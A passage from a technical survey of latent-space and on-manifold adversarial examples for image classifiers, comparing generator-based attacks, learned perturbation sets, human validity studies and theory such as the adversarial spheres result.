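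The two kinds of percentage also measure different things. Song and colleagues searched until they had 1,000 images per class that the classifier got wrong, and people assigned 88.8% of those images to the intended class. This figure measures how reliable the generator is. It gives little information about how often the classifier fails, because a classifier with very few errors could produce the same figure if the search eventually found them. For the digit 1, the share was only 57.3% against one classifier and 48.3% against the other.

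Still, classifiers really did mislabel thousands of the images, and most of these errors were specific to one classifier. Song and colleagues tested five other classifiers on the valid images that had fooled the adversarially trained digit network of Mądry and colleagues. Those classifiers labelled between 77% and 95% of the images correctly, which would be unlikely if the images were illegible.

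People shown a generated digit and a real one picked out the generated digit 77% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Song and colleagues ran PGD with a budget large enough for a similar success rate, people picked out the PGD images 88% to 93% of the time.

### Learning the perturbation

Variational methods train a network to produce the perturbed code. In Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, one encoder gives several codes for a real input and a second encoder learns changed versions of them. Training keeps each changed code close to its original and the decoded image close to the input, while pushing the classifier towards a wrong answer. They object that Zhao and colleagues and Song and colleagues force the codes into a bell curve, which may fit the data badly. Their own method represents the distribution with a set of samples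 that move towards probable regions and repel one another, so that they don't all end up in the same place. (Wong and Kolter's learned perturbation sets also come from a trained encoder and decoder, but they learn from pairs of real images and their altered versions.)

### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model builds an image in many small denoising steps, which gives an attacker many chances to intervene. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) describes an earlier method, AdvDiffuser, that adds an adversarial perturbation at every step, which requires an extra gradient calculation each time. *Deceptive Diffusion* avoids these extra calculations by training a new diffusion model on images that have already been attacked. The model then generates adversarial images by ordinary denoising, in roughly the same proportion as in its training data.

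*AdvDiff* (2023) uses an existing diffusion model that can generate images of a requested class. At each step, the model pulls the image towards the true class, say "burger", and the gradient of the target classifier pulls it towards a wrong one, say "banana". In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) found that this tends to produce an ordinary burger with a faint perturbation on top. Their explanation is that images which fool the classifier lie imperceptibly close to natural ones. The easiest way to do both is therefore to generate a natural image and add a little noise, so the latent attack ends up as a norm-bounded one.

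Collins and colleagues made two main changes. They averaged the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the image before computing the gradient, because faint adversarial noise rarely survives rotation or cropping. They also steered the image towards the overlap between the two classes. Leaving out scale factors, the combined pull at each step is

(1 − μ) · [towards "burger"] + μ · [towards "banana and burger"] + s · [classifier's gradient towards "banana"]

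with μ = 0.2 and s adjusted to the classifier. If the finished image doesn't fool the classifier, the procedure raises μ and s and tries again.

Images from a search guided by one ImageNet classifier fooled that classifier 99.3% of the time when the chosen wrong class was similar to the true one. The average success rate across nine classifiers, including the guiding one, was 68.2%, compared with 45.7% for plain guidance and 17.6% for PGD.

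This success rate counts every image that a classifier doesn't assign to the intended class, which is valid only if the image still shows that class. An image made from the prompt "banana and burger" may well show both. Any classifier could then reasonably label it "banana", and the attack would look highly transferable. Collins and colleagues say that visible flaws inflated the success rate in one of their settings.

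They also measured how closely their images resemble ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. Lower scores mean a closer resemblance. The images with randomly chosen wrong classes scored 77.3, compared with 92.4 for plain guidance. The version with similar wrong classes transferred better but resembled ImageNet-A less, scoring 95.9, slightly worse than plain guidance with the same choice of classes (92.7).

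An attack meant for the classifier can also fool the image generator. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, warn that if an attacker computes gradients through the whole denoising process, it is hard to tell which of the two has been fooled. A fooled generator prompted for a burger might draw something else. Their method runs an unguided version of the denoising process alongside the guided one and limits the L2 distance between the two.

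### Encoding a real photograph

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, perturb a real photograph using only the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They encode the photograph and adjust the code for 150 steps to raise the loss of one classifier. At each step they average over four randomly resized and cropped copies, so that the attack still works after the preprocessing that different classifiers apply. Every ten steps, they slightly blur the change to the code. They then test the finished image on classifiers not used in the search.

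Guided by ResNet-50, the attack succeeded 89.9% of the time on average across nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, while the best rival attack reached 83.4%. The decoded changes are mostly smooth and broad. They fooled a smoothed classifier 64.1% of the time, more often than any rival attack did, but they are far larger than the radii that smoothing certifies.

The code may move any distance, but a penalty applies when any pixel value changes by more than 16/255. This threshold has little effect on the success rate, which stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9% as Shaar and colleagues varied it from 4/255 to 32/255. The finished images have a signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 20/255, more than the 16/255 that was meant to be the maximum.

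In one study, eight participants judged 91.5% of the untouched photographs to be originals, but only 19.0% of those altered by the latent attack and 19.2% of those altered by a pixel attack. Eight people are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that the latent attack's changes were harder to see.

### Starting points, limits and costs

| Attack | Starting point | Limit on the change | Cost |
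|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | Real image | 0.3 per latent number | Up to 200 gradient steps |
| Zhao and colleagues | Real image | None; keeps the nearest error found | 5,000 decoded images per round |
| Song and colleagues | Random code | Penalty beyond 0.1 per latent number (for handwritten digits) | 100 to 500 gradient steps per attempt |
| Dia and colleagues | Real image | Codes and images kept close to the originals | Training a second encoder |
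| Collins and colleagues | Random noise | None | About 103 seconds per image |
| Shaar and colleagues | Real image | Penalty beyond 16/255 per pixel value | About 38 seconds per image |

The times in seconds come from different graphics cards, so they are only roughly comparable. The card that took 38 seconds for a latent attack took 0.53 seconds for the fastest pixel attack. Much of the difference comes from running a large decoder at every step of the latent attack.

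An attack that starts from a real image changes it before the search begins, because dec(enc(x)) is not exactly x. Zhao and colleagues found that refining the inverter's code for each image could improve their results. Stutz and colleagues report that their on-manifold examples of clothes and faces differ visibly from the real images, and they attribute this to the learned decoders.

Shaar and colleagues measured the effect of encoding and decoding photographs without any attack. The reconstructions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.98 decibels, or a typical pixel change of about 13/255, which is outside the usual L-infinity ball of 4/255 for ImageNet. Their mean squared error was about 42% of the error in the finished adversarial images, and they counted as successful attacks in 10.2% of cases.

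Latent tests on real images should therefore begin by reporting the classifier's accuracy on the reconstructions. Otherwise, errors caused by the autoencoder will look like successes of the search. Attacks that start from a random code or from noise don't have this problem because they have no original to reproduce, but they do require a check that the generated images look like real ones.

### Average error and worst case

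As with any perturbation set, sampling a box of codes at random estimates an average error rate, in this case the share of codes that lead to an error:

average error = P(f(G(z + u)) ≠ y), with u drawn at random from the box

A search tries to find out whether there is any such code at all:

worst case = 1 if f(G(z + u)) ≠ y for some u in the box, and 0 otherwise

Stutz and colleagues used a box in which each of ten latent numbers can move by up to 0.3 either way. Suppose the classifier fails only when the first five numbers all rise by more than 0.2. Each number rises that much in one sixth of its range, so the errors fill (1/6)^5, or about one part in 7,800, of the box. A thousand random draws have a 12% chance of finding an error. A gradient search could find one in a few dozen steps if the loss rises steadily in that direction, and the classifier would then fail the worst-case test even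 though its average error is 0.013%.

Sampling codes from the whole normal distribution, instead of from a box around one code, estimates the classifier's error rate over everything the generator produces. This estimate is close to the ordinary test error if the generator reproduces the data well.

The random search of Zhao and colleagues falls in between. It looks for an extreme case, the nearest error, but can find only errors that it happens to sample. Their latent codes for digits have 64 dimensions, and 5,000 samples cover very little of that space, so the search will usually miss small pockets of error and stop where errors are fairly common. This may partly explain why, across 80 classifiers, the search found more distant errors for those with higher ordinary accuracy.

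Flaws in the decoder can also distort the results of a latent search more than an average error rate over random codes. If 1% of the codes decode to malformed images, those images can add at most one percentage point to the average error rate. But a search selects for images that the classifier gets wrong, and malformed images are likely to be among them, so they may make up a large part of what it finds. The 1s that Song and colleagues generated may be an example, since people did not accept roughly half of them as 1s. Images found by latent search therefore need a human check much more than images drawn at random.

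## What makes a perturbed input a realistic test

The usual argument for latent tests is that they resemble what a classifier will meet in use. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Real inputs lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold.
2. The generator's outputs match the inputs on that manifold.
3. A small change to a latent code keeps the true label.
4. The errors that classifiers make in deployment occur on inputs of this kind.
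5. Therefore latent tests predict failures in deployment better than norm-bounded tests do.

The argument uses "realistic" in several senses, and an image can be realistic in one sense without being realistic in another.

### Four meanings of "realistic"

A perturbed image may look natural to a person, be likely under the data distribution, keep its true label, or be something an adversary or the environment would actually produce.

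A photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it looks natural because it is an ordinary photograph. The sign is still a stop sign, and anyone with a sticker can make this change. But if the training photographs contain no stickers, the image is very unlikely under the training distribution, and a generator trained on those photographs will rarely produce it. A latent perturbation that turns a handwritten 5 into a 6 may produce a natural-looking image that is as likely as any other digit, but it changes the label.

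| Changed input | Looks natural | Likely under the data | Keeps its label | Would occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with a sticker | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if someone puts it there |
| 5 that now reads as a 6 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as an ordinary 6 |
| Digit with faint adversarial static | Nearly | No | Yes | Only if someone edits the file |
| Photograph of a dog redrawn as a cartoon | No | No | Yes | Rarely |

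Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They point out that a heavily edited picture of a dog can be valid but still look extremely unrealistic. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a study in which people rate realism and label preservation separately, and can say they are unsure of the label.

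Software that estimates how likely an image is can be stricter or more lenient than people about which images are valid. Riccio and Tonella tested two automated validators, each of which trains a VAE on the classifier's training data and rejects images that the VAE reconstructs badly. One validator rejected 63% of a set of handwritten digits with slight pixel noise because their backgrounds were no longer completely black. Whenever two human assessors agreed about one of these digits, they accepted it. On ImageNet, neither validator rejected anything, because the VAEs had learned textures and edges well enough to reconstruct almost any picture. People rejected some of those images as incoherent patchworks.

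### Where real inputs lie

The low estimates of intrinsic dimension support a loose form of the first premise, but it is much harder to say whether a particular photograph is on the manifold. Kindermans and Staats (2022) point out in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that different lenses distort images in different ways and that compression leaves its own traces. Real photographs therefore contain small distortions, so whether a little noise takes an image off the manifold depends on which cameras and file formats one considers.

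To avoid this problem, they made images whose manifold they knew exactly. Each image shows a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A latent code determines the curve's shape, so a program can compute the true label for any code, including one that an attack has changed. With natural images, researchers need another way to determine what a generator produces.

### Two tests for a learned perturbation set

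Wong and Kolter check a generator against pairs consisting of an image x and an altered version x̃, such as the same photograph in fog. Their generator g takes the image itself as an input as well as a code z, so the code only has to describe the alteration. The learned perturbation set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ||z|| ≤ ε}

The set has the *necessary subset* property, with approximation error at most δ, if it contains some image x′ with

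d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ

where d is a distance such as mean squared error. In other words, the set doesn't miss the real alteration by much. To measure the error, Wong and Kolter run PGD on the code to bring g(z, x) as close as possible to x̃. The search may not find the best code, so the true error can be smaller than the measured one.

The second property, *sufficient likelihood*, concerns random draws. Let p_ε be a probability distribution over codes in the ball, and let each code define a bell-curve distribution over images, p_θ, centred on θ = g(z, x). The property holds at level δ if

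E[p_θ(x̃)] ≥ δ, with z drawn from p_ε

A set could have the first property and still do badly on the second if only one very unusual code produced fog. Adversarial testing needs the first property because the set must not leave out real alterations. The second matters more for estimating average performance or generating extra training images.

### Why a conditional VAE can satisfy them

Wong and Kolter use a conditional VAE, in which every part of the model takes the original image x as an input. The encoder takes both x and the perturbed image x̃ and outputs a narrow distribution over latent codes. A second network, the prior, takes only x and outputs the distribution from which the model samples codes after training. The training loss penalises errors in reconstructing x̃ and differences between the two distributions.

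Suppose that training has brought the average squared reconstruction error for a pair down to D. Let K_i be a bound on the mismatch between the two clouds in latent dimension i, and let r be the radius of a ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. Their first theorem guarantees a code that reproduces x̃ with a squared error of at most

δ = D / (1 − α)

and whose distance from the centre of the prior, in standard deviations, is at most

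ε = B·r + √(K_1 + K_2 + …)

B is a constant that approaches 1 as the mismatches shrink.

The bound on the error follows from an argument about averages. With D = 0.09 and α = 0.1, δ is 0.1. The codes in the ball hold 90% of the probability, so if they all had errors above 0.1, they alone would raise the average error above 0.09. At least one code must therefore have an error of at most 0.1. The extra terms in ε are needed because this ball surrounds the encoder's distribution, while the perturbation set surrounds the prior's.

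The second theorem bounds the average error of random draws. Its bound is δ multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with r and the mismatches, so it is much weaker. Both theorems also assume that the model has already fitted the pair in question. How well the set covers new images is an empirical matter, which Wong and Kolter measured on test data:

| Alteration | Approximation error | Average error of random draws |
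|---|---|---|
| Rotating, scaling and moving handwritten digits | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 12 corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Changes of lighting in photographed scenes | 0.006 | 0.049 |

The digits have the largest error partly because a slightly misplaced thin stroke differs from the original at many pixels. Even the CIFAR-10 error is not negligible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical pixel difference of about 0.07, or 18/255, which is more than twice the usual L-infinity budget for norm-bounded attacks. The closest image in the set therefore still differs from the real corrupted photograph, so a certificate over the set does not strictly cover that photograph.

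Neither property limits how much the rest of the set differs from real alterations. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error that is zero for almost all codes but has one narrow spike. If the spike is 100 high and 0.0002 wide, the average error over normally distributed codes is below 0.01. Random draws will almost never hit the spike, but an adversarial search may well find it. On CIFAR-10, such a search found images in the set with an error of 0.17, over 30 times the approximation error.

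Some of that distance is legitimate, because a set that contains both fog and blur must contain images far from any one foggy photograph. Wong and Kolter argue that a threat model should be too large rather than too small. This is right for certificates, since a certificate for an oversized set also covers the smaller set that matters. A failed test is harder to interpret, because the misclassified image may be one that the set should have excluded.

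### Training and certifying on the learned set

The CIFAR-10 corruptions are software effects such as simulated fog, blur and JPEG compression, all at their highest severity. Half of them correspond to codes no longer than 3.9, and three quarters to codes no longer than 10.2. Wong and Kolter trained classifiers in several ways and tested them on these corruptions, on three further corruptions left out of training, and against a worst-case search of the learned set. The table gives accuracies in percent:

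| Training | 12 corruptions | 3 unseen corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| On the corrupted images | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| On random draws from the learned set | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial, on the learned set | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
| Adversarial, on an L-infinity ball | 71.2 | 80.3 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

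The worst-case columns favour classifiers trained on the learned set, since the same generator produced both the training and test images. The corruption columns are better evidence. There, training on the learned set beat training directly on corrupted images by about three to five points. The adversarial search helped in the worst-case test but added almost nothing beyond random draws on the corruptions.

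They also certified classifiers by applying randomized smoothing to the code instead of the pixels. At the highest noise level they tried, the smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 39.4% of test images for every latent perturbation within radius 3.9, which covers most blur from an out-of-focus lens and most JPEG compression. It certified no images at radius 10.2. The random codes at that noise level have a length of about 23, close to the edge of the set, which is at 28.

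For lighting, they used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 different lights. The network had to name the material at every pixel. The best one under a worst-case search was adversarially trained on the learned set, with 35.4% of pixels correct at the full radius, compared with 27.1% for a network trained directly on the photographs. On real photographs under varied lighting, the order was reversed: 41.7% for the adversarially trained network and 45.2% for the other. So in this case the latent test picked the network that did worse on real images. (The certified network was right on 12.4% of pixels for all lighting codes up to the median length.)

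### What people see in generated tests

The best generators can now produce images that experts can't tell from real ones, at least in narrow domains. In *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026), 11 specialists tried to pick the real microscope image from each pair. They were right in 56 of 110 trials (50.9%), about what guessing would give. The generated images came from ordinary sampling, though, with no search for ones that a classifier gets wrong.

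Riccio and Tonella tested images from such searches. They ran five test generators, starting from images of the digit 5 or, for ImageNet, of pizza, and kept the images that fooled a classifier. Two of 220 online assessors judged each image by choosing its class or rejecting it. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, assessors accepted as digits 100% of the images from Sinvad and 99% of those from Feature Perturbations, both latent generators. But only 58% and 54% of these valid images still showed a 5. DLFuzz, which adds faint pixel noise, kept the label 99% of the time.

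The gap was wider on photographs of house numbers. People accepted 90% of Sinvad's images as house numbers, but only 9% of those had kept their label. One image, made from a 5, looked like a 1. Even DLFuzz kept only 50% of the labels here, so the low scores may be partly because these small, blurry photographs are hard to read. On ImageNet, Feature Perturbations scored 100% on both measures, but with only 20 images.

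Sinvad's perturbations are large, so its poor results don't show that small latent perturbations change labels. It repeatedly adds a random number with a standard deviation of 1 to an entry of the code, whereas Stutz and colleagues limited the total change in each entry to 0.3. Its search can also leave the range of codes that the decoder was trained on. Riccio and Tonella suspect that this is why it did worse than Feature Perturbations, which stays within that range.

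Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used the same search to compare VAEs, GANs and a diffusion model. The search starts from up to 100 latent codes per generator whose images the classifier gets right. It keeps the changed codes that bring the classifier closest to an error, recombines them and adds random noise, doubling the noise if it makes no progress. It stays within the range of codes seen in training. The study involved 364 people, two for each image.

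With the larger of two starting step sizes, nearly every search succeeded in fooling the classifier. The table shows how many of the resulting images people judged both valid and still of the original class:

| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
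| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

People confirmed 363 of the 1,104 apparent errors in the table, about a third. The diffusion model did best on CIFAR-10 and pizzas and worst on both kinds of digit. Maryam and colleagues suggest that a model trained on colour pictures adapts badly to greyscale ones. The VAE's high percentages on ImageNet come from few images, because the classifier recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 starting teddy bears and 25 of its pizzas.

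A tester can make generated images more believable by moving their codes towards the average code. If w is a code and w̄ the average, this method, called truncation, replaces w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where ψ is at most 1. With ψ = 0.6, for instance, the code keeps 60% of its distance from the average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used a GAN to mix the codes of two classes until a classifier changed its answer. Two assessors then judged whether each image was a valid example of its original class. For digits, they accepted 11 of 25 images without truncation and 20 of 25 with ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the share rose from 52% to 68%.

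These samples are small. Truncation also made the digits more alike as it made them more believable, and a measure of the perceptual difference between them fell from 0.194 to 0.152. A generator that produces only typical 5s will rarely produce an unrealistic one, but it will also leave out the unusual handwriting on which a classifier is most likely to fail.

Many evaluations still have no human check. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) scores four generators on the errors they find, their attack success, and the size and visibility of the changes. A generator that turned 5s into convincing 6s could do well on the first two measures, because the classifier's answer would differ from the original label.

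### Small latent moves and the true label

The curve images of Kindermans and Staats allow a cleaner test of whether small changes to the latent code preserve the label, because a program recomputes the label after each attack. They trained a classifier on 66 million of these images until it reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones. Then they ran PGD on the latent code with L2 budgets from about 0.02 to 4.8. Accuracy fell the most at a budget of 0.075, to 94.8%.

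Larger budgets did less damage. They changed the true label more often, and some of the resulting curves were easier to classify than the originals. If Kindermans and Staats had kept the old labels, as most latent tests have to, they would have counted each change of true label that the classifier recognised as a new error, and the attack would have seemed stronger at larger budgets. The assumption that small latent moves preserve the label therefore holds only up to a budget that depends on the image. For example, a very small move can change the label of a curve that almost touches itself.

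### Where classifiers actually fail

The curves also give some support to the premise that ordinary errors occur on the kind of input that latent attacks find. About 6% of all test images lay within a latent distance of 0.01875 of a change in the true label, compared with 53% of the images that the classifier got wrong. Errors found by the latent attack also tended to be closer to such a change than typical images were, and they looked ambiguous to people. An attack on the pixels with an L2 budget of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86% and succeeded on easy and difficult curves alike, so the errors it found were much less like the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

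Deployed classifiers face more than fresh samples from the process that produced their training data. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, looked for failures under changes of background, weather, and material or colour. Their attack needs no access to the inside of the classifier and works like this:

1. A multimodal language model looks at a photograph and proposes one edit of each kind in words.
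2. An image editor carries out the edits, and the classifier returns its scores for the results.
3. The attack combines edits, keeping a combination if it brings the classifier closer to an error.
4. The language model sees which edits worked best and proposes more specific versions of them.
5. When the classifier gives a wrong answer, the language model checks that the main object is still there and that the edit looks plausible. If it rejects the image, the search continues.

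With at most 100 queries per photograph, the attack succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of photographs, depending on which of eight ImageNet classifiers it targeted. The best earlier query-based attack on each classifier reached between 21% and 83%. Successful searches took 6 to 14 queries on average, so plausible-looking edits that cause errors can't be very rare among the edits the attack tries. The two adversarially trained classifiers were the easiest to fool.

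Many of the edits also worked on other photographs. Song, Go and Jung applied the instructions that had fooled one classifier, unchanged, to 21,500 new images of the same classes. Eleven classifiers misclassified, on average, 42% to 44% of the edited images. That figure may include photographs they would have got wrong without any edit, so the comparison with simpler instructions, written without the guided search, is more informative. Those instructions led to errors on 27% to 31% of images. The search had therefore found weaknesses that affected whole classes of object as well as particular photographs.

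However, no person checked the labels. The language model that proposed the edits was also used to check whether each edited image still showed the object. In tests by Maryam and colleagues, about two thirds of the apparent errors failed a human check. This attack uses a different editor and search, so the proportion may differ, but its success rates above 90% probably include some images that a person would reject. The attack also measures how easily someone can find an edit that causes an error, not how often weather or a change of background would cause the same error by chance.

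### Do latent tests predict failures in use?

A direct test of the argument's conclusion would score many classifiers under both latent and norm-bounded attacks, then check which set of scores better matched the classifiers' failures in deployment. None of these studies did that. The closest are the work on curves, which favours latent tests, and the lighting experiment, in which the latent test ranked two networks in the wrong order.

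If the inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the training data, an ordinary held-out test set already estimates the error rate, using real images and known labels. If they come from a different distribution, a generator trained on the old data may be unable to produce them. Latent tests are most useful between these extremes, for inputs that a generator can make by recombining what it has learned but that are too rare to appear in a test set, such as a familiar object in an unusual pose and poor light.

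### Accidents and attackers

Even if latent tests predicted accidental failures better, they would not necessarily be the right tests for security, because an attacker can choose any input that works and has no reason to stay on the manifold. The curve classifier, for example, kept 94.8% accuracy under the strongest latent attack, but anyone able to edit the pixels could have made it misclassify most images without a visible change.

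Riccio and Tonella similarly consider pixel perturbations more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because such patterns hardly ever occur in the field unless a camera malfunctions. Testing for accidents mainly involves measuring the average error rate, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs. A worst-case search of plausible inputs is also useful where a single rare failure would be very harmful. Testing for attacks has to cover the worst input the attacker can produce, regardless of how often it would otherwise occur or how strange it looks.

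An attacker's access determines which inputs they can produce. For someone who can edit the image file, a norm ball is a reasonable minimum set of changes to test. Someone who can only alter the scene is limited to physical changes, such as the graffiti on road signs and patterned glasses that Wong and Kolter mention. A sticker changes a small group of pixels by a large amount, so the resulting image usually falls outside the norm ball. It also falls outside the range of a generator trained on clean signs.

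Wong and Kolter's method could cover stickers if someone photographed the same signs with and without them and trained a generator on the pairs. The learned set would then represent the kinds of sticker in the photographs. An attacker who knew this could pick a different kind, so a tester would have to keep collecting new examples.

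## Whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold

The curve classifier that Kindermans and Staats trained withstood latent attacks far better than barely visible pixel attacks. The off-manifold hypothesis is a common explanation for such gaps. It holds that training images lie on or near the data manifold, so training determines a network's predictions there but leaves them largely unconstrained elsewhere. An ordinary attack then moves the image slightly off the manifold, where the predictions are unreliable.

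The hypothesis is that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold and that classifiers are reliable on it. If both claims were true, moving every input to the nearest point on the manifold would be a good defence. Researchers built several defences of this kind with generative models, and attackers broke them. Kindermans and Staats think the idea was sound but the generative models were not good enough. However, the defences would also fail if classifiers made many errors on the manifold.

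### How far ordinary attacks move from the manifold

Stutz and colleagues ran PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and measured how far the adversarial images were from the manifold. The decoder for FONTS, their synthetic dataset of letters, is exact, so they could search for the shift, shear, scale and rotation that brought the letter closest to the adversarial image, with the typeface and letter held fixed. The closest letter was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, which means the attack had left the manifold almost at right angles.

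EMNIST has no exact decoder, so Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold around each adversarial image with its 50 nearest neighbours in the data. The differences between the original image and these neighbours give 50 directions in which real characters vary. They then calculated how much of the perturbation a combination of these directions could reproduce, and counted the rest as distance from the manifold. This distance was again nearly the full length of the perturbation. Images from the latent attack were clearly closer to the manifold. A variant of this measurement gave the same result on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

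However, almost any perturbation would give this result. On average, only 50/784, or 6.4%, of the squared length of a random direction in a space of 784 pixels lies within a given 50-dimensional subspace. Random noise would therefore move an image off the subspace by about 97% of the noise's length. On FONTS, where the six transformation parameters give six directions, the figure would be over 99%. So the measurements show that ordinary adversarial examples are off the manifold, but not that leaving it makes them adversarial.

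Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect right angles. Let g(x) be the expected loss at x, and suppose that training has made g constant on the manifold near x:

1. Take a nearby point x′ on the manifold. Since g(x′) = g(x), the mean value theorem gives a point c on the line between them where ∇g(c) · (x′ − x) = 0.
2. As x′ approaches x, the direction of x′ − x becomes tangent to the manifold, and ∇g(c) approaches ∇g(x).
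3. The gradient at x is therefore perpendicular to every direction along the manifold.

If the loss doesn't change along the manifold, an attack that follows the gradient will leave the manifold at once. But if there are errors on the manifold near x, the loss must rise towards them, and a gradient attack can move partly in that direction.

More recent evidence comes from *embeddings*, the lists of numbers by which a network represents an image internally. *GeoDetect* (2026) compares the embeddings of clean and attacked photographs in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The embeddings of attacked photographs vary more in the directions where those of clean photographs vary little. This supports the first claim for a much larger model than those studied in 2018, although leaving the manifold of embeddings is not the same as leaving the manifold of images.

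### Latent attacks and test error

Stutz and colleagues studied how robustness depends on ordinary accuracy by training five networks on each of several training set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images. They ran both kinds of attack and measured the success rate, the share of correctly classified test images that the network misclassified after the attack.

With more training data, test error and the success rate of latent attacks both fell. This relationship was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where Stutz and colleagues think the decoders' images were too unlike the classifier's real mistakes. It also appeared on CelebA, where the networks labeled photographs of faces as male or female, even though most of the altered faces looked unrealistic.

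The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed with more data, except on adversarially trained networks. At a budget as large as 0.3, this could be because the attack almost always works. For one type of network, the success rate stayed near 100% however accurate the network was, which would hide any gain in robustness. But on CelebA, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the perturbations and came to the same conclusion. Results were similar for attacks with an L2 budget and for other network designs.

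Stutz et al. (2019) conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", since an on-manifold adversarial example is an input that the data distribution could produce and the classifier gets wrong. However, a low test error doesn't guarantee that latent-space attacks will fail, because an attack needs only one error within reach of the starting image.

Training on images from latent attacks reduced test error, which is what one would expect if those images resemble the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The size of the gain depended on the decoder:

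- On FONTS, the exact decoder gave a large gain, especially with few training images, and a learned decoder did nearly as well.
- On EMNIST, the learned decoders gave a smaller but still significant gain.
- On Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, which are harder to model, most of the gain disappeared.

On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Stutz and colleagues recovered the gain without a generative model by searching for the worst shift, shear, scaling and rotation of each training image. The smaller gains with learned decoders were therefore probably due to the decoders rather than the classification tasks.

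On FONTS, networks trained on pixel attacks needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normally trained ones. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the extra off-manifold noise patterns the network has to learn.

### Errors between two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found classifier errors on a data manifold that they knew exactly. The manifold consists of two spheres in 500-dimensional space, both centered at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each sphere is one class, so an input's distance from the origin determines its true label.

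A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points from two concentric spheres, made no errors on 20 million new ones. A PGD attack on this network rescaled each point to its original length after every step, so that the point stayed on its sphere and kept its true label. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

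This network is extremely accurate on the manifold, yet most points on the inner sphere are close to an error that is also on the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues found no such errors when they trained the same network on spheres with 10 to 90 dimensions, although the attack may have missed some. With 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error was about 0.7.

A simpler network explains how errors can be so rare and still so close. After a rotation of the input, it computes

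α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer sphere" if the total exceeds 1. It is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Suppose that α₁ is 1.2. The point on the inner sphere with z₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere gets a total of 1.2, so the network wrongly places it on the outer sphere. But a random point on the inner sphere spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so each z² is about 1/500 and the total is close to the average of the α's. The network gets such a point right as long as that average is suitable, even if many of the individual α's are wrong. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the 500 were wrong, although Gilmer and colleagues estimate the error rate at no more than one in 100 billion.

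They also prove that some of this closeness is unavoidable. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomized smoothing. For errors to be as far as possible from most points, they must all lie in a single cap around one pole. But nearly all of the area of a high-dimensional sphere is close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost that far. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. Across 60 networks of three designs, the measured distances were close to the limit.

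The proof depends on how the data are spread out. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result, that nearly every point is close to the class boundary when the classes occupy enough of a high-dimensional sphere. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives a contrasting example, in which each class occupies only a small part of a 100-dimensional sphere and a robust classifier exists.

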